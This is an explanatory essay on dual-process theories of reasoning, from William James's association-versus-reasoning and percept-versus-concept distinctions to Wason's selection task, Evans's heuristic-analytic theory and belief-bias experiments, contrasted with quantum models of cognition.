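# Dual-process theories of reasoning from William James to Sloman and Evans, and how they differ from quantum models of cognition

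## Background: reasoning tasks, processes and probability

Dual-process theories of reasoning hold that people reach conclusions through two kinds of mental process. One is quick and intuitive, and produces an answer without effort. The other is slow and deliberate, and the person works the answer out, sometimes by following a rule. The distinction is ancient, and many writers have drawn it independently. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) dates its use as a theory of reasoning to the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers have since asked whether people reason in two ways or only one, and whether anyone can state the answer in mathematics precisely enough for an experiment to prove it wrong.

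Critics have pressed both questions. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules, so a single theory can cover them. *Only One?* (2013), a reply to Evans and Stanovich, argues that the theory they prefer looks much like the single-process account they oppose. Gigerenzer, writing alone, complained of a "backwards development from precise theories to surrogates". Another group of researchers starts from mathematics, applying the probability rules of quantum theory to human judgement. Dual-process theorists and quantum researchers both work from experiments in which people give answers that logic or probability theory forbids, and two such experiments are enough to set out the problem.

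### Validity and believability

An argument is logically valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. Whether anyone believes the conclusion is a separate matter. Consider this syllogism, an argument with two premises and one conclusion:

- No addictive things are cheap.
- Some cigarettes are cheap.
- Therefore, some cigarettes are not addictive.

Most people think the conclusion is false, yet the argument is valid. By the second premise, some cigarettes are cheap, and by the first, those cigarettes are not addictive. Nearly everyone believes the conclusion "some addictive things are not cigarettes", but it does not follow from the same premises. Both premises could be true in a world where the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, and there this conclusion would be false.

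Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, used arguments of this kind to set logic against belief. They gave 24 undergraduates four problems each, wrapped in short passages written like current-affairs articles. The instructions told the students to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. Other people had already rated the conclusions for believability on a seven-point scale, giving the believable ones about 6 and the unbelievable ones about 3. The students accepted the conclusions at these rates:

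| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

The students were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, but only 27% of the time when the two conflicted. Psychologists call this tendency to favour believable conclusions belief bias. Believability raised acceptance of invalid arguments by 84 percentage points, but of valid arguments by only 46.

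An earlier explanation held that people make such errors because they misread the premises, taking "all A are B" to mean that all B are A. Evans and colleagues ruled out this explanation by using only premises of the forms "no A are B" and "some A are B", which mean the same when reversed. The sample was small, but in all three experiments the bias appeared and was stronger for invalid arguments.

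Logic also had an effect. Among the unbelievable conclusions, students accepted 46% of the valid ones and only 8% of the invalid ones, so they were not relying on belief alone. Two separate processes could explain these results, one checking the conclusion against belief and the other checking it against the premises, but so could a single process that weighed both kinds of information.

### The conjunction rule and the Linda problem

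Classical probability, the kind that obeys the axioms of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, contains a very simple law about the word "and". The probability that A and B are both true can never exceed the probability that B is true:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

The probability that A and B both occur cannot exceed the probability of B. B can occur with A or without it, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those two cases, and neither can be negative. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the conjunction rule. They point out that it holds whether or not A and B are related, and in several rival theories of uncertainty.

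They then showed how readily people break it. Their best-known problem describes a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She has a degree in philosophy, and in her student days she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The task is to rank eight statements about her from most to least probable:

1. She teaches in an elementary school.
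2. She works in a bookstore and takes yoga classes.
3. She is active in the feminist movement.
4. She is a psychiatric social worker.
5. She belongs to the League of Women Voters.
6. She is a bank teller.
7. She sells insurance.
8. She is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the eighth statement cannot be more probable than the sixth. Of 88 undergraduates without training in statistics, 89% ranked the eighth higher. So did 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school, all of whom had taken advanced courses in probability. Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to notice the overlap and correct themselves. To make the overlap more obvious, they removed the other six statements and asked 142 new undergraduates which of the two was more probable. Again, 85% chose the conjunction. This error is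 called the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman then tried a series of "increasingly desperate manipulations". They reworded the plain statement to make Linda a bank teller "whether or not" she was also a feminist activist, and 57% still rated the conjunction higher. When they offered $10 for a winning bet, 56% bet on the conjunction. They also gave 58 students two arguments, one that all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers and the other that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. The second convinced 65% of the students more. The fallacy fell to a minority only among social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and were tested on a version that set the two statements in plain view, and 36% of them still committed it.

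Tversky and Kahneman propose that people answer a question about probability by judging how well each description matches Linda. They call this match representativeness. Similarity doesn't follow the conjunction rule, because adding a detail can increase it. Adding eyebrows to a sketch of a face makes it look more like another face with eyebrows, and adding feminism to "bank teller" makes the description more like Linda. When Tversky and Kahneman asked a separate group to rank the statements by resemblance alone, 85% put the feminist first, the feminist bank teller next and the bank teller last. Across the statements, the average rankings by resemblance and by probability correlated at 0.98.

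When questioned afterwards, most of the students had seen that one category sat inside the other, but not that this determined which description was more probable. One accepted the rule but said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Steven Sloman later took the problem as a case of two systems giving contradictory answers at once. Others blame the wording, since "and" and "probable" have several everyday meanings.

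The Linda result has held up, but it does not extend to every character. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, asked 1,032 people recruited online to estimate how many of 100 people like Linda would fit a description. The average estimate was about 10 in the group asked about bank tellers and about 19 in a separate group asked about bank tellers who were also feminists. For a second character, James, a college dropout from a bohemian family, the average estimates were about 18 for Republicans and 15 for Republicans who were also artists, which is consistent with the conjunction rule. The fallacy appears to depend on the story, so a theory that predicted it for every conjunction would be wrong.

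Calling an answer a fallacy assumes a standard of good reasoning. *Reason and Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Faucher, 1999) distinguishes the study of how people reason from the study of how they ought to reason, and both from judging the first by the second. Most psychologists in this field judge reasoning by what the philosopher Edward Stein named the "Standard Picture", on which good reasoning follows the rules of logic and probability theory. *Rationality & Psychology* (Samuels and Stich, 2004) notes that philosophers dispute how to get from theorems about probability to rules for how people should think. Dual-process theories and quantum models mainly aim to describe reasoning, so either could describe people's answers to the Linda problem correctly without showing that those answers are good.

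### Process, system and mode

Much of the disagreement over "two ways of reasoning" comes from confusing processes, systems and modes. *A framework for building cognitive process models* (Jarecki, Tan and Jenny, 2020) defines a process as a change in the state of a cognitive system over time. A system is the mental or neural machinery that undergoes the change. A mode is a style of thinking, such as being thorough or hasty.

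Evans and Stanovich distinguish two types of process. Type 1 processes are autonomous, meaning that they run by themselves once triggered, and they make no demand on working memory, the small store in which a person holds and handles information from moment to moment. Type 2 processes need working memory. They also allow cognitive decoupling, which is keeping a supposition apart from what one takes to be true. Working through the cigarette syllogism properly requires decoupling, because the reasoner has to suppose that nothing addictive is cheap, as the first premise states. Other familiar contrasts, such as fast against slow or unconscious against conscious, tend to go along with the two types without defining them, so a quick answer doesn't prove that a Type 1 process produced it.

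The distinction between two types of process does not imply two systems. Stanovich introduced the labels "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999, and they became popular, but he and Evans have since dropped them because they suggest exactly two mechanisms. Built-in modules, habits and well-practised skills all run autonomously, and there is no reason to suppose that a single mechanism underlies them all. Some theorists also hold that humans have an evolutionarily old mind and a new one, but this is a much bolder hypothesis, and evidence for two types of process does not establish it.

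On this view, modes are different ways of doing Type 2 thinking. Two people may both reason deliberately about Linda, one checking every statement against the others and one stopping at the first answer that seems good enough. Such differences lie on a continuum, which critics have cited as evidence against two distinct kinds of process. Evans and Stanovich reply that these critics have mistaken modes for types. The reply is fair, but they still need to explain how an experimenter could tell a very low-effort Type 2 process from a Type 1 process.

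### From a verbal theory to a mathematical model

The theories in the previous paragraphs describe in words which parts of the mind are involved and roughly what they do. Busemeyer (2006), in *Introduction to Cognitive Modeling*, describes how to turn such a theory into a mathematical model. The theorist restates the assumptions as formulas, adds whatever detail the words left out, estimates the unknown quantities, or parameters, from some of the data, and then compares the model's predictions with those of a rival. The outcome often leads the theorist to rework the theory and begin again. Busemeyer thinks it matters which of two models does better, but that it is pointless to ask whether either is true, since every model simplifies and enough data will refute any of them.

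The belief-bias figures show the benefit of making a verbal claim exact. Take the claim that people sometimes answer by logic and sometimes by belief. In the simplest exact version, each answer comes from logic with probability *p* and from belief otherwise. Everyone should then accept the valid argument with the believable conclusion, a share *p* should accept the valid but unbelievable one, and a share 1 − *p* should accept the invalid but believable one. In the data, 46% of students accepted the valid but unbelievable argument. That makes *p* equal to 0.46, so about 54% should have accepted the invalid but believable one, but 92% did. No value of *p* comes near both figures, so this model is wrong. The data don't rule out the verbal claim, because "sometimes" fits many other arrangements of logic and belief.

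The usual complaint against verbal theories is that they are too flexible. Van Lissa, Peikert and colleagues (2026), in *To Be FAIR*, cite an account of short-term memory that psychologists admire for its clarity, in which people hold on to words by silently rehearsing them. The account doesn't specify details such as how fast the words fade or in what order people rehearse them. At least 144 different models are compatible with it, so testing one of them does not test the theory.

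Theories stated only in words can also mislead the researchers who use them. Categorisation researchers once concluded that people sort new objects by comparing them with an average example, or prototype, because people classified the prototype better than the examples they had trained on, even though they had never seen it. A competing theory held that people compare a new object with every example they remember. Busemeyer reports that when someone expressed this theory as equations, it predicted the same advantage for the prototype, so the evidence did not favour either theory.

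To settle whether there are two processes, a model of reasoning must also describe how the mind reaches its answers, since a formula can produce the right answers without doing so. Jarecki and colleagues give the example of prospect theory, a model of choice between gambles that multiplies the subjective value of each payoff by a subjective weight for its probability but does not specify which of the two the mind works out first. By their definition, a process model must include intermediate stages between the information and the response, and those stages must have testable consequences of their own, for instance for response times or the order in which people look things up. When Jarecki and colleagues asked 62 researchers which of 116 published models were process models, the agreement score was 0.27, below the usual mark of 0.60 for good agreement.

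### Quantum probability without quantum physics

Quantum models of cognition borrow from physics a set of rules for calculating probabilities in which the order of events can matter, so that "A and then B" need not have the same probability as "B and then A". Their proponents use these rules to derive the Linda result, among others. Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Applying Quantum Principles to Psychology*, state that the approach does not assume the brain is any kind of quantum computer. Ordinary nerve cells may be enough, since the review *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) cites work in which a classical model of neurons gives rise to quantum-like behaviour. Penrose and Hameroff, by contrast, claim that quantum computation takes place in microtubules, tiny structures inside nerve cells. The usual objection, which *Bayes or Heisenberg* (2025) traces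 to calculations that Tegmark published in 2000, is that quantum states in the brain break down far too fast to compute anything. This objection does not apply to the psychological models.

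## William James's two distinctions, 1890 and 1911

Writers on dual-process theory often name William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, as a forerunner, but they do not all mean the same passage. In 1890 James distinguished association from reasoning. In a book published in 1911, after his death, he distinguished percepts from concepts. Only the 1890 distinction concerns two ways of reaching a conclusion, but the researchers who apply quantum mathematics to concepts cite the 1911 book.

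### Association and reasoning, 1890

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James described much everyday thinking as a train of images, each calling up the next. A sunset may remind a traveller of the ship's deck from which he saw one last summer, then of his companions on the voyage, then of the arrival in port. It may instead bring to mind myths about the sun, then Homer, then the question whether Homer could write. James said such thoughts are linked either by contiguity, meaning that the two things went together in the person's past, or by similarity. The thoughts are mostly of whole things, and the thinker hardly knows how he moves from one to the next.

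The shortest trains of thought have only two members, as when someone hears the dinner bell and expects dinner because the two have come together before. Animals make such inferences too, and James believed that these inferences account for most of what people know, even the recognition of a patch of colour as a distant house.

Thinking of this kind is "only reproductive". It brings back what experience has already joined, and it gives no help with a thing whose behaviour the thinker has never observed. Reasoning is "productive". A good reasoner who meets quite unfamiliar objects can, with a little time, work out what to expect of them. James made this ability to deal with novel data the defining mark of reasoning, and he explained it by the way a reasoner takes a fact apart:

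1. The reasoner starts with a concrete fact, S.
2. From the many attributes of S, the reasoner picks out one, M, and treats it as the essence of S.
3. The reasoner recalls that M brings with it a certain consequence, P.
4. Since S contains M, and M brings P, the reasoner concludes that S has P.

James called finding M in S "sagacity", and promptly recalling what follows from M "learning". In a syllogism, sagacity supplies the minor premise, "S is M", and learning supplies the major premise, "M is P". He thought sagacity was rarer, because it is easier to learn an old rule than to see a fresh aspect of a thing. The new step in reasoning therefore usually lies in how the reasoner conceives of S. Laboratory syllogisms leave this step out. Evans and colleagues gave their students both premises about cigarettes, so the students only had to see what followed. The Linda problem is closer to what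 James meant. Most of the students questioned about it had noticed that one category lies inside the other (M) but had missed what this implies for probability (P).

One of James's own examples takes place on a train. It is winter, the train has not yet started, and the stove is filling the carriage with smoke. A passenger asks the brakeman to stop it. The brakeman answers that it will stop when the train moves, and when the passenger asks why, he replies, "It always does." He has joined two whole events in his mind because he has so often seen one follow the other. An acute passenger who had never seen that stove could have reached the same answer by reasoning:

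- When the train moves, air streams across the mouth of the stove-pipe (S is M).
- Smoke leaves a pipe faster when air streams across its mouth (M is P).
- So when the train moves, the smoke will go out through the pipe and stop filling the carriage (S is P).

Both men would be right about this stove. But in a new case, such as a smoking stove on a boat, the brakeman would have to wait and see, while the reasoning passenger could predict that wind across the top of the pipe would clear the smoke.

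James gave two reasons why the extracted attribute leads to P more readily than the whole situation does. First, moving air is more general than a railway stove, so the reasoner has met it far more often and knows its behaviour better. Second, moving air has far fewer consequences. A smoky carriage suggests so many things that the useful one is easy to miss, whereas air streaming across a pipe suggests only a few.

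Nothing in S marks the attribute M as its true essence. Paper is a writing surface to someone who is writing, and fuel to someone who needs a fire. James held that the reasoner usually wants the result P from the start and searches S for an attribute that leads to it. Someone who wanted a different result would have to pick a different attribute.

### What James allowed to association

James called some associative thought rational, though not reasoning in the strict sense, and he did not treat association as a source of error. For example, a train of associations may remind us to write to a friend abroad. He relied on association himself. The flame of his lamp shook unless he raised the collar holding the chimney about a sixteenth of an inch. He discovered this by accident and kept a small wedge in place without having worked out the cause.

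Association by similarity also helps people reason. An attribute is hard to notice in a single thing, but it stands out if that thing calls to mind several others that share the attribute and differ in most other ways. Scientists do the same deliberately when they collect many cases of a phenomenon to find its law. James thought that, after practical and aesthetic interests, association by similarity was people's chief help in finding M, and he attributed genius to an extreme degree of it. In his view, only an exceptional mind would have seen a likeness between an apple and the moon. He was also lenient towards bad explanations that offer a parallel case. Someone who says that snow is white for the same reason as soapsuds or whipped eggs has given another example instead of a reason, but finding parallel cases is the first step towards the reason.

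In James's account of reasoned thought, similar things come to mind, and then the thinker notices what makes them similar. He thought poets and critics often stop at the first step, while scientists and philosophers go on to name the likeness. He called analysis the higher stage, but thought it absurd to rank every analytic mind above every intuitive one.

Experts, too, often judge without being able to say why. A doctor's feeling that a patient will die, or a dentist's that a tooth will break, comes from all the earlier cases that the present one dimly resembles. James repeated the story of an old judge who advised a new one never to give reasons for his decisions, since the decisions would probably be right and the reasons surely wrong. Practice can even make reasoning look like association, because steps that a thinker once took one at a time drop out of awareness. James thought this was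 why some admirable investigators are notoriously bad lecturers.

James's evidence was mostly anecdote. A friend had taken his terrier down to a dirty boat and told it to fetch the sponge from the house, a third of a mile away. The dog had no training with boat or sponge, but it brought the sponge back. James explained this by contiguity in an unusually observant dog. If the terrier had found no sponge and brought a mop instead, he would have called it reasoning, because the dog would have picked out the attribute that mops and sponges share, the capacity to take up water. An experimenter could run this good test, but James only imagined it. He had no better evidence for placing "savages" between animals and educated Europeans, or for holding that women's intuition could not cope with new and complex matters. Those rankings are prejudice, and the distinction between association and reasoning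 does not depend on them.

### Percepts and concepts, 1911

James left his introduction to philosophy, *Some Problems of Philosophy* (James, 1911), unfinished when he died in August 1910, and he had asked that its readers be told it was "fragmentary and unrevised". Its fourth chapter contrasts percepts, which the senses deliver, with concepts, which thought makes from them. According to James, percepts are continuous. At any moment colours, sounds and pressures run into one another, and only attention puts boundaries between them. Concepts are discrete, in that each means just what it means and nothing else. For example, people carve constellations out of the sky, and days and nights out of time.

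Percepts cover only the here and now. Without concepts, James wrote, people would live like a sea anemone on its rock, taking whatever the waves brought. Concepts let people look for what is absent, prepare for what is coming and explain what they see. A physicist, for instance, explains the pressure of a gas by treating it as the blows of molecules against the walls of the container, and then sees that crowding the molecules together must make the blows more frequent. This explanation follows the 1890 scheme, with the swarm of molecules as M, and James referred readers back to the 1890 chapter for the practical uses of conception.

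James wrote that percepts and concepts "interpenetrate and melt together", and that neither alone gives complete knowledge of reality. People need both, "as we need both our legs to walk with". At the end of the chapter he compared them to the two blades of a pair of scissors, both of which are needed to cut.

James had held some version of this distinction for most of his career. O'Shea (2019), in *William James on Percepts, Concepts, and the Function of Cognition*, traces it to an 1885 article. There James proposed that a percept knows a thing by resembling it and acting on it, directly or indirectly, and that a concept knows a thing if it can lead the thinker to such a percept. O'Shea thinks James did not properly answer there an objection associated with Kant, Hegel and, later, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. The objection is that to know that something is blue, rather than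 merely have a sensation, a person must already have some grip on when one can and cannot tell colours by looking. If so, perceptual knowledge involves concepts, and James's image of two legs makes percepts and concepts look more separable than they are.

James's 1890 and 1911 distinctions are nearly the same on the reasoning side, since picking out M means forming a concept of S. But in 1890 he contrasted reasoning with trains of remembered things, and in 1911 he contrasted concepts with present sensation. By the 1890 account, the traveller whose thoughts drift from a sunset to Homer is associating. By the 1911 account, everything in that train of thought after the sunset seems to be conceptual, because perception does not reach beyond the present and James used "idea" and "thought" as synonyms for "concept".

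### Who cites which distinction

Sloman (1996), in *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning*, uses the 1890 distinction. His associative system relies on similarity and contiguity in time, James's two links. His rule-based system applies rules to symbols, and a general rule works like James's "M is P", which holds for any S that contains M. Evans and Stanovich observe that dual-process theories in different fields of psychology originally developed independently of one another, so James is not necessarily the source of them all.

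Diederik Aerts, who models concepts with the mathematics of quantum theory, and his colleagues cite the 1911 book. In *Classical Logical versus Quantum Conceptual Thought*, Aerts and D'Hooghe (2008) date the book to 1910 and credit James with the idea of "two legs of thought". They also put in quotation marks a sentence that compares thought to walking and ends "we also need both conceptual and perceptual modes to think". That sentence is a paraphrase, and it changes the claim. James held that people need both percepts and concepts for complete knowledge of fact, not that they need both to think. He wrote that adults often have trains of concepts with no percepts among them, and that the truths of mathematics would stand even if the world of the senses vanished.

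The "two legs" wording reappears in *A Quantum Probability Explanation in Fock Space for Borderline Contradictions* (Sozzo, 2013). *A New Fundamental Evidence of Non-Classical Structure in the Combination of Natural Concepts* (Aerts, Sozzo and Veloz, 2015) reprints the sentence with its quotation marks and lists James with Sloman and Evans as proponents of "dual route models of cognition". *Quantum Theory and Conceptuality* (Aerts, 2011) cites James's book on percepts, Freud, Sloman and several others together as sources for a single "dual process theory".

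James's 1911 distinction between percepts and concepts only loosely matches Aerts and D'Hooghe's two layers of thought, one logical and one quantum. They warn that James uses "conceptual" for the logical mode, whereas they use it mainly for the quantum layer. James's percepts also differ from the quantum layer itself. In that layer, a combination such as "fruits or vegetables" acts as a new concept, and a person judges directly whether an olive belongs to it. In James's 1911 terms, this judgement is entirely conceptual, so his percepts are not an early version of the quantum layer. His association by similarity, from the 1890 chapter, would be a closer match.

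Several of these papers also pair James with Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis. In *The Interpretation of Dreams* (1899), Freud distinguished a primary process, which follows wishes and shapes dreams, from a secondary process, which takes account of reality. Aerts and D'Hooghe remark that the two became popularly known as the subconscious and the conscious. James fits that idea poorly, because in 1890 he examined ten arguments for an unconscious mind and rejected them all. Weber, in *James's Critiques of the Freudian Unconscious*, shows that Freud used many of the same arguments in 1915 without acknowledging James's replies. Other scholars, however, have read James as a supporter of a Freudian unconscious. In the 1890 chapter, the person whose thoughts drift from a sunset to Homer is aware of each image but not of why one follows another.

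### Whether James described two systems

In James's 1911 distinction between percepts and concepts, percepts supply what concepts are about, and James added that the act of conceiving is itself part of the flow of feeling. The distinction does not give the mind two systems of reasoning, because percepts by themselves reach no conclusions and so cannot give a rival answer to a problem. Someone who believes in an old mind and a new one could still quote James, since he called thought "a superadded function" and said that in humans sensation and thought vary independently.

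The 1890 distinction is a better candidate, since association and reasoning both reach conclusions, but James explained the difference between them by "a single peculiarity" of the brain. He supposed that in habitual thinking one whole system of brain cells discharges into another, in a nearly constant order. In reasoning, part of the earlier activity persists while the rest changes, and the part that persists varies between occasions. He thought the same persistence produces association by similarity and, in a stronger form, attention. On this view, reasoning, association by similarity and attention differ in degree, with routine association by contiguity at the bottom of the scale. James admitted that the physiology was a guess, so it is evidence of what he believed but not of how brains work.

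James came closest to describing two competing processes in a footnote on hypnosis. A hypnotised person looks at a sheet of ruled paper while the hypnotist briefly points to one of the lines. When shown the sheet again a little later, the subject almost always picks the right line. The hypnotist can keep track of it only by watching the spot or counting the lines. James's explanation was that the subject takes in the general look of the page, which the habit of analysis prevents other people from doing. He added that anyone who stops analysing will be surprised by how well they do. Analysis and general impression seem to interfere with each other here, but James described them as states that one person can move between, which makes them modes in Jarecki and colleagues' sense, not systems.

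Sloman bases his case for two systems on experiments in which people seem to believe two contradictory answers to the same problem at once. James described no such conflict. In his stove example, the brakeman and the reasoning passenger give the same answer, and James remarked that association by similarity and true reasoning may have identical results.

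## Wason and Evans: heuristic and analytic processes, 1966 to 1989

James thought the hard step in reasoning was picking out the aspect of a situation that matters. In 1966 the British psychologist Peter Wason published a puzzle that tests this step almost in isolation. People have to decide which facts they need before they can draw a conclusion, and most choose wrongly. Wason and his colleague Jonathan Evans explained these errors by proposing two kinds of thinking. Evans and Stanovich trace dual-process theories of reasoning to a 1975 paper by Wason and Evans and a 1989 book by Evans.

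### The four-card task

In the selection task, every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Four cards on a table show A, D, 3 and 7. The experimenter gives the rule "If a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other" and asks which cards a person must turn over to find out whether the rule is true or false.

Only a card with an A on one side and a number other than 3 on the other would make the rule false. A card is therefore worth turning only if its hidden side could complete that combination:

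- **A:** the hidden number might not be 3, so this card must be turned.
- **D:** the rule has no bearing on cards with a D, whatever number is on the back.
- **3:** the hidden letter might be an A or something else, and neither would break the rule, because other letters may also go with a 3.
- **7:** the hidden letter might be an A, so this card must be turned.

The correct choice is A and 7. In Wason and Shapiro (1971), in *Natural and contrived experience in a reasoning problem*, the combined results of four earlier experiments cover 128 students. The rule in those experiments concerned D and 3. With A in place of D, the students chose as follows:

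| Cards chosen | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A and 3 | 59 | 46% |
| A only | 42 | 33% |
| A, 3 and 7 | 9 | 7% |
| A and 7 (correct) | 5 | 4% |
| Other combinations | 13 | 10% |

Lucas (2007), in a thesis on the task, puts the usual success rate below 10%. Evans's *In two minds* (2003) puts it at 10 to 20%.

People fail the selection task even when they understand what would break the rule. Wason and Shapiro had 12 students turn over 24 cards one at a time and judge whether each made a similar rule true, made it false or had no bearing on it. Almost all their judgements were correct, but only two of the 12 then solved the selection task. Another 12 students had to name a hidden value that would make the rule true or false. Five of them then solved the task, but the difference between the groups was small enough to be chance.

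An inability to draw the necessary inference also cannot explain why most people fail to choose the 7. The inference is that if the rule is true and the number is not 3, the letter is not A. Evans reports in *Deductive Reasoning* that about 60% of people accept this inference when an experimenter presents it to them, based on 11 studies with 457 participants. Far fewer think of using it when they have to decide for themselves which cards matter.

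Some theorists dispute that A and 7 is the right answer. Wason and Shapiro themselves suggested that students might treat the four cards as a sample from a larger pack. Each card with both an A and a 3 would then make the rule a little more probable, just as repeated observations support a scientific generalisation. Anyone who thinks this way has a reason to turn over the 3, and some students' accounts of their reasoning fitted this idea.

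### From confirmation to matching

Wason first thought that people were trying to prove the rule true. He had reported something similar in his first paper on reasoning, published in 1960. In that study, he told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, which they had to discover by proposing other sets of three. The rule was "any increasing numbers". Many people guessed something narrower, such as numbers going up by two, and tested only sets that fitted their guess, so they never learned that it was wrong. Evans, in *Reasoning, Biases and Dual Processes*, credits the paper with strong claims about bias at a time when most writers on reasoning stressed how rational people are.

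On this explanation, people turn over the A and the 3 because finding the two together would confirm the rule. In *Reasoning about a Rule* (1968), Wason attributed the difficulty to a fixed expectation that sentences will match the facts they describe. He tried two kinds of "therapy" to break the expectation, and neither helped.

Evans tested the confirmation explanation by putting the word "not" into the rule: "If a card has an A on one side, it does not have a 3 on the other." Someone trying to confirm this rule would turn over the A and the 7, hoping to find an A paired with a number other than 3. Most people still choose the A and the 3, which is now the correct answer because only a card with both breaks the rule. They choose the cards named in the rule, a tendency Evans called matching bias.

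Lucas describes the full version of the test, which Evans and a colleague named Lynch published in 1973. They put "not" in the first half of the rule, the second half, both or neither. For the cards A, D, 3 and 7, the possible strategies then lead to these choices:

| Rule | To confirm it | To falsify it (correct) | To match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A, then 3 | A and 3 | A and 7 | A and 3 |
| If A, then not 3 | A and 7 | A and 3 | A and 3 |
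| If not A, then 3 | D and 3 | D and 7 | A and 3 |
| If not A, then not 3 | D and 7 | D and 3 | A and 3 |

With Wason's original rule, confirming and matching lead to the same cards, so his experiments could not tell them apart. With the other three rules, they lead to different cards. Evans and Lynch found that people consistently favoured the cards named in the rule, whether or not it contained "not". Matching bias means that people are more likely to choose a card with a given logical role when the rule names it, though not everybody picks the A and the 3 every time. For example, people choose the number card that could falsify the rule more often when that card is the 3 than when it is the 7.

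Matching bias also appears with rules worded "A only if 3" or "there is not both an A and a 3", and when people are asked to invent cards that would break a rule. It is less consistent with "either … or" rules. Lucas reports that some experimenters found no matching, some found a weak effect and one found the reverse.

### Wason and Evans, 1975

Matching bias left a puzzle, because people never said they were matching. In a paper with the cautious title *Dual processes in reasoning?*, Wason and Evans (1975) gave the selection task with both kinds of rule, one with "not" in its second half and one without, and asked people to write down why they had chosen each card. Evans describes the results in *Deductive Reasoning*:

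- With the rule "If A, then 3", people who turned over the A typically wrote that they were looking for a 3, and those who turned over the 3 that they were looking for an A. They gave as their reason that this would make the rule **true**.
- With the rule "If A, then not 3", people chose the same cards and said that they were looking for the same hidden values. They now gave as their reason that this would make the rule **false**.

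The second set of reasons is logically sound on its own. But if the written reasons had caused the choices, adding the word "not" to a rule must have led people who had wanted to confirm rules to understand falsification. Wason and Evans thought it more likely that people picked the matching cards in both cases for a reason they were unaware of, and then found a justification that suited the rule. They inferred that one kind of thinking had produced the choice and another had produced the explanation.

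The account makes a prediction that does not depend on matching. If people invent their reasons afterwards, they should be able to justify a solution they did not choose. A follow-up experiment tested this by telling separate groups that different solutions were correct and asking them to explain why. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they had been given, right or wrong, and most were highly confident in those reasons. This shows how easily people can justify an answer on request, but people who chose their own cards may still have had reasons beforehand.

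The method is also open to objection, because Wason and Evans asked people to justify their choices and may have received justifications for that reason alone. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that what people say while solving a problem can reveal which information they are attending to. Wason and Evans's evidence best supports a narrower claim, that people's reasons are a poor guide to why they chose the cards. A single process could select the cards by matching, and people could still describe it badly. The second process proposed in 1975 also had little to do with reaching answers, so it could not explain how anyone solves such a problem.

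### Evans's theory of 1984

In 1984 Evans gave the second process a share in producing the answer. His heuristic-analytic theory divides reasoning into two stages, one after the other:

1. Heuristic processes pick out the parts of the problem that seem relevant, drawing on its wording and on what the person already knows. They work before the person is aware of having chosen anything.
2. Analytic processes reason about what the heuristic processes selected, and about nothing else. They lead to a conclusion or a decision.

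A person can therefore reason carefully and still go wrong. The heuristic processes may drop logically relevant information, so the analytic processes never consider it. The heuristic processes may also keep logically irrelevant information, which then influences the conclusion.

People make both errors in the selection task when they drop the 7, which is relevant, and keep the 3, which is not. Evans proposed that the word "if" directs attention to the case where the first half of the rule is true, which makes the A seem relevant. Mentioning the 3 makes it seem relevant even if the rule says "not", because a person who denies that there is a 3 is still talking about 3s. Nothing in the rule brings the 7 to mind. When people begin to think analytically, they therefore consider the A and the 3, and they can easily find a reason to turn over each.

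Evans used the word "heuristic" differently from Tversky and Kahneman. For them, a heuristic is a short cut that supplies the answer, such as judging by representativeness. Evans's heuristic processes supply the material for reasoning, and the answer comes later. James's 1890 account is closer to Evans's, since his reasoner also has to extract an attribute before drawing a conclusion from it. But James used this step to explain why some people reason well, while Evans used his to explain why most people make the same mistakes.

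Evans's theory fits the Linda problem less well. Someone might rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" because the overlap between the two categories never seemed relevant. But most students still found the argument from resemblance more convincing when Tversky and Kahneman presented it alongside the argument from overlap. Those students had not dropped the relevant information, so on Evans's theory they must have gone wrong by keeping irrelevant information. The theory doesn't specify why resemblance should then outweigh overlap.

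### Belief bias as a conflict

In belief bias, the irrelevant information is what people already know about the conclusion. The experiments that Evans and colleagues published in 1983 used four kinds of syllogism:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No police dogs are vicious, but some highly trained dogs are. So some highly trained dogs are not police dogs. |
| Valid, unbelievable | Nothing nutritional is cheap, but some vitamin tablets are. So some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. |
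| Invalid, believable | Nothing addictive is cheap, but some cigarettes are. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. |
| Invalid, unbelievable | No millionaires work hard, but some rich people do. So some millionaires are not rich. |

The two invalid arguments have the same form, so a person who went by logic alone would treat them alike. Two more experiments followed the first, with its 24 students. The table gives the percentage of conclusions that people accepted in each, with an average weighted by the number of people:

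| Kind | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% | 89% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% | 56% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% | 71% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% | 10% |

The second and third experiments ruled out other explanations for the first experiment's results. In the second, one group of 16 read the premises without the surrounding passage, and another group never had to explain their answers. Neither change made a significant difference. In the third, Evans and colleagues rearranged the premises so that nobody could score well by noticing where the word "some" appeared. They also told people twice to answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed logically. When logic and belief conflicted, people were still right only 43% of the time.

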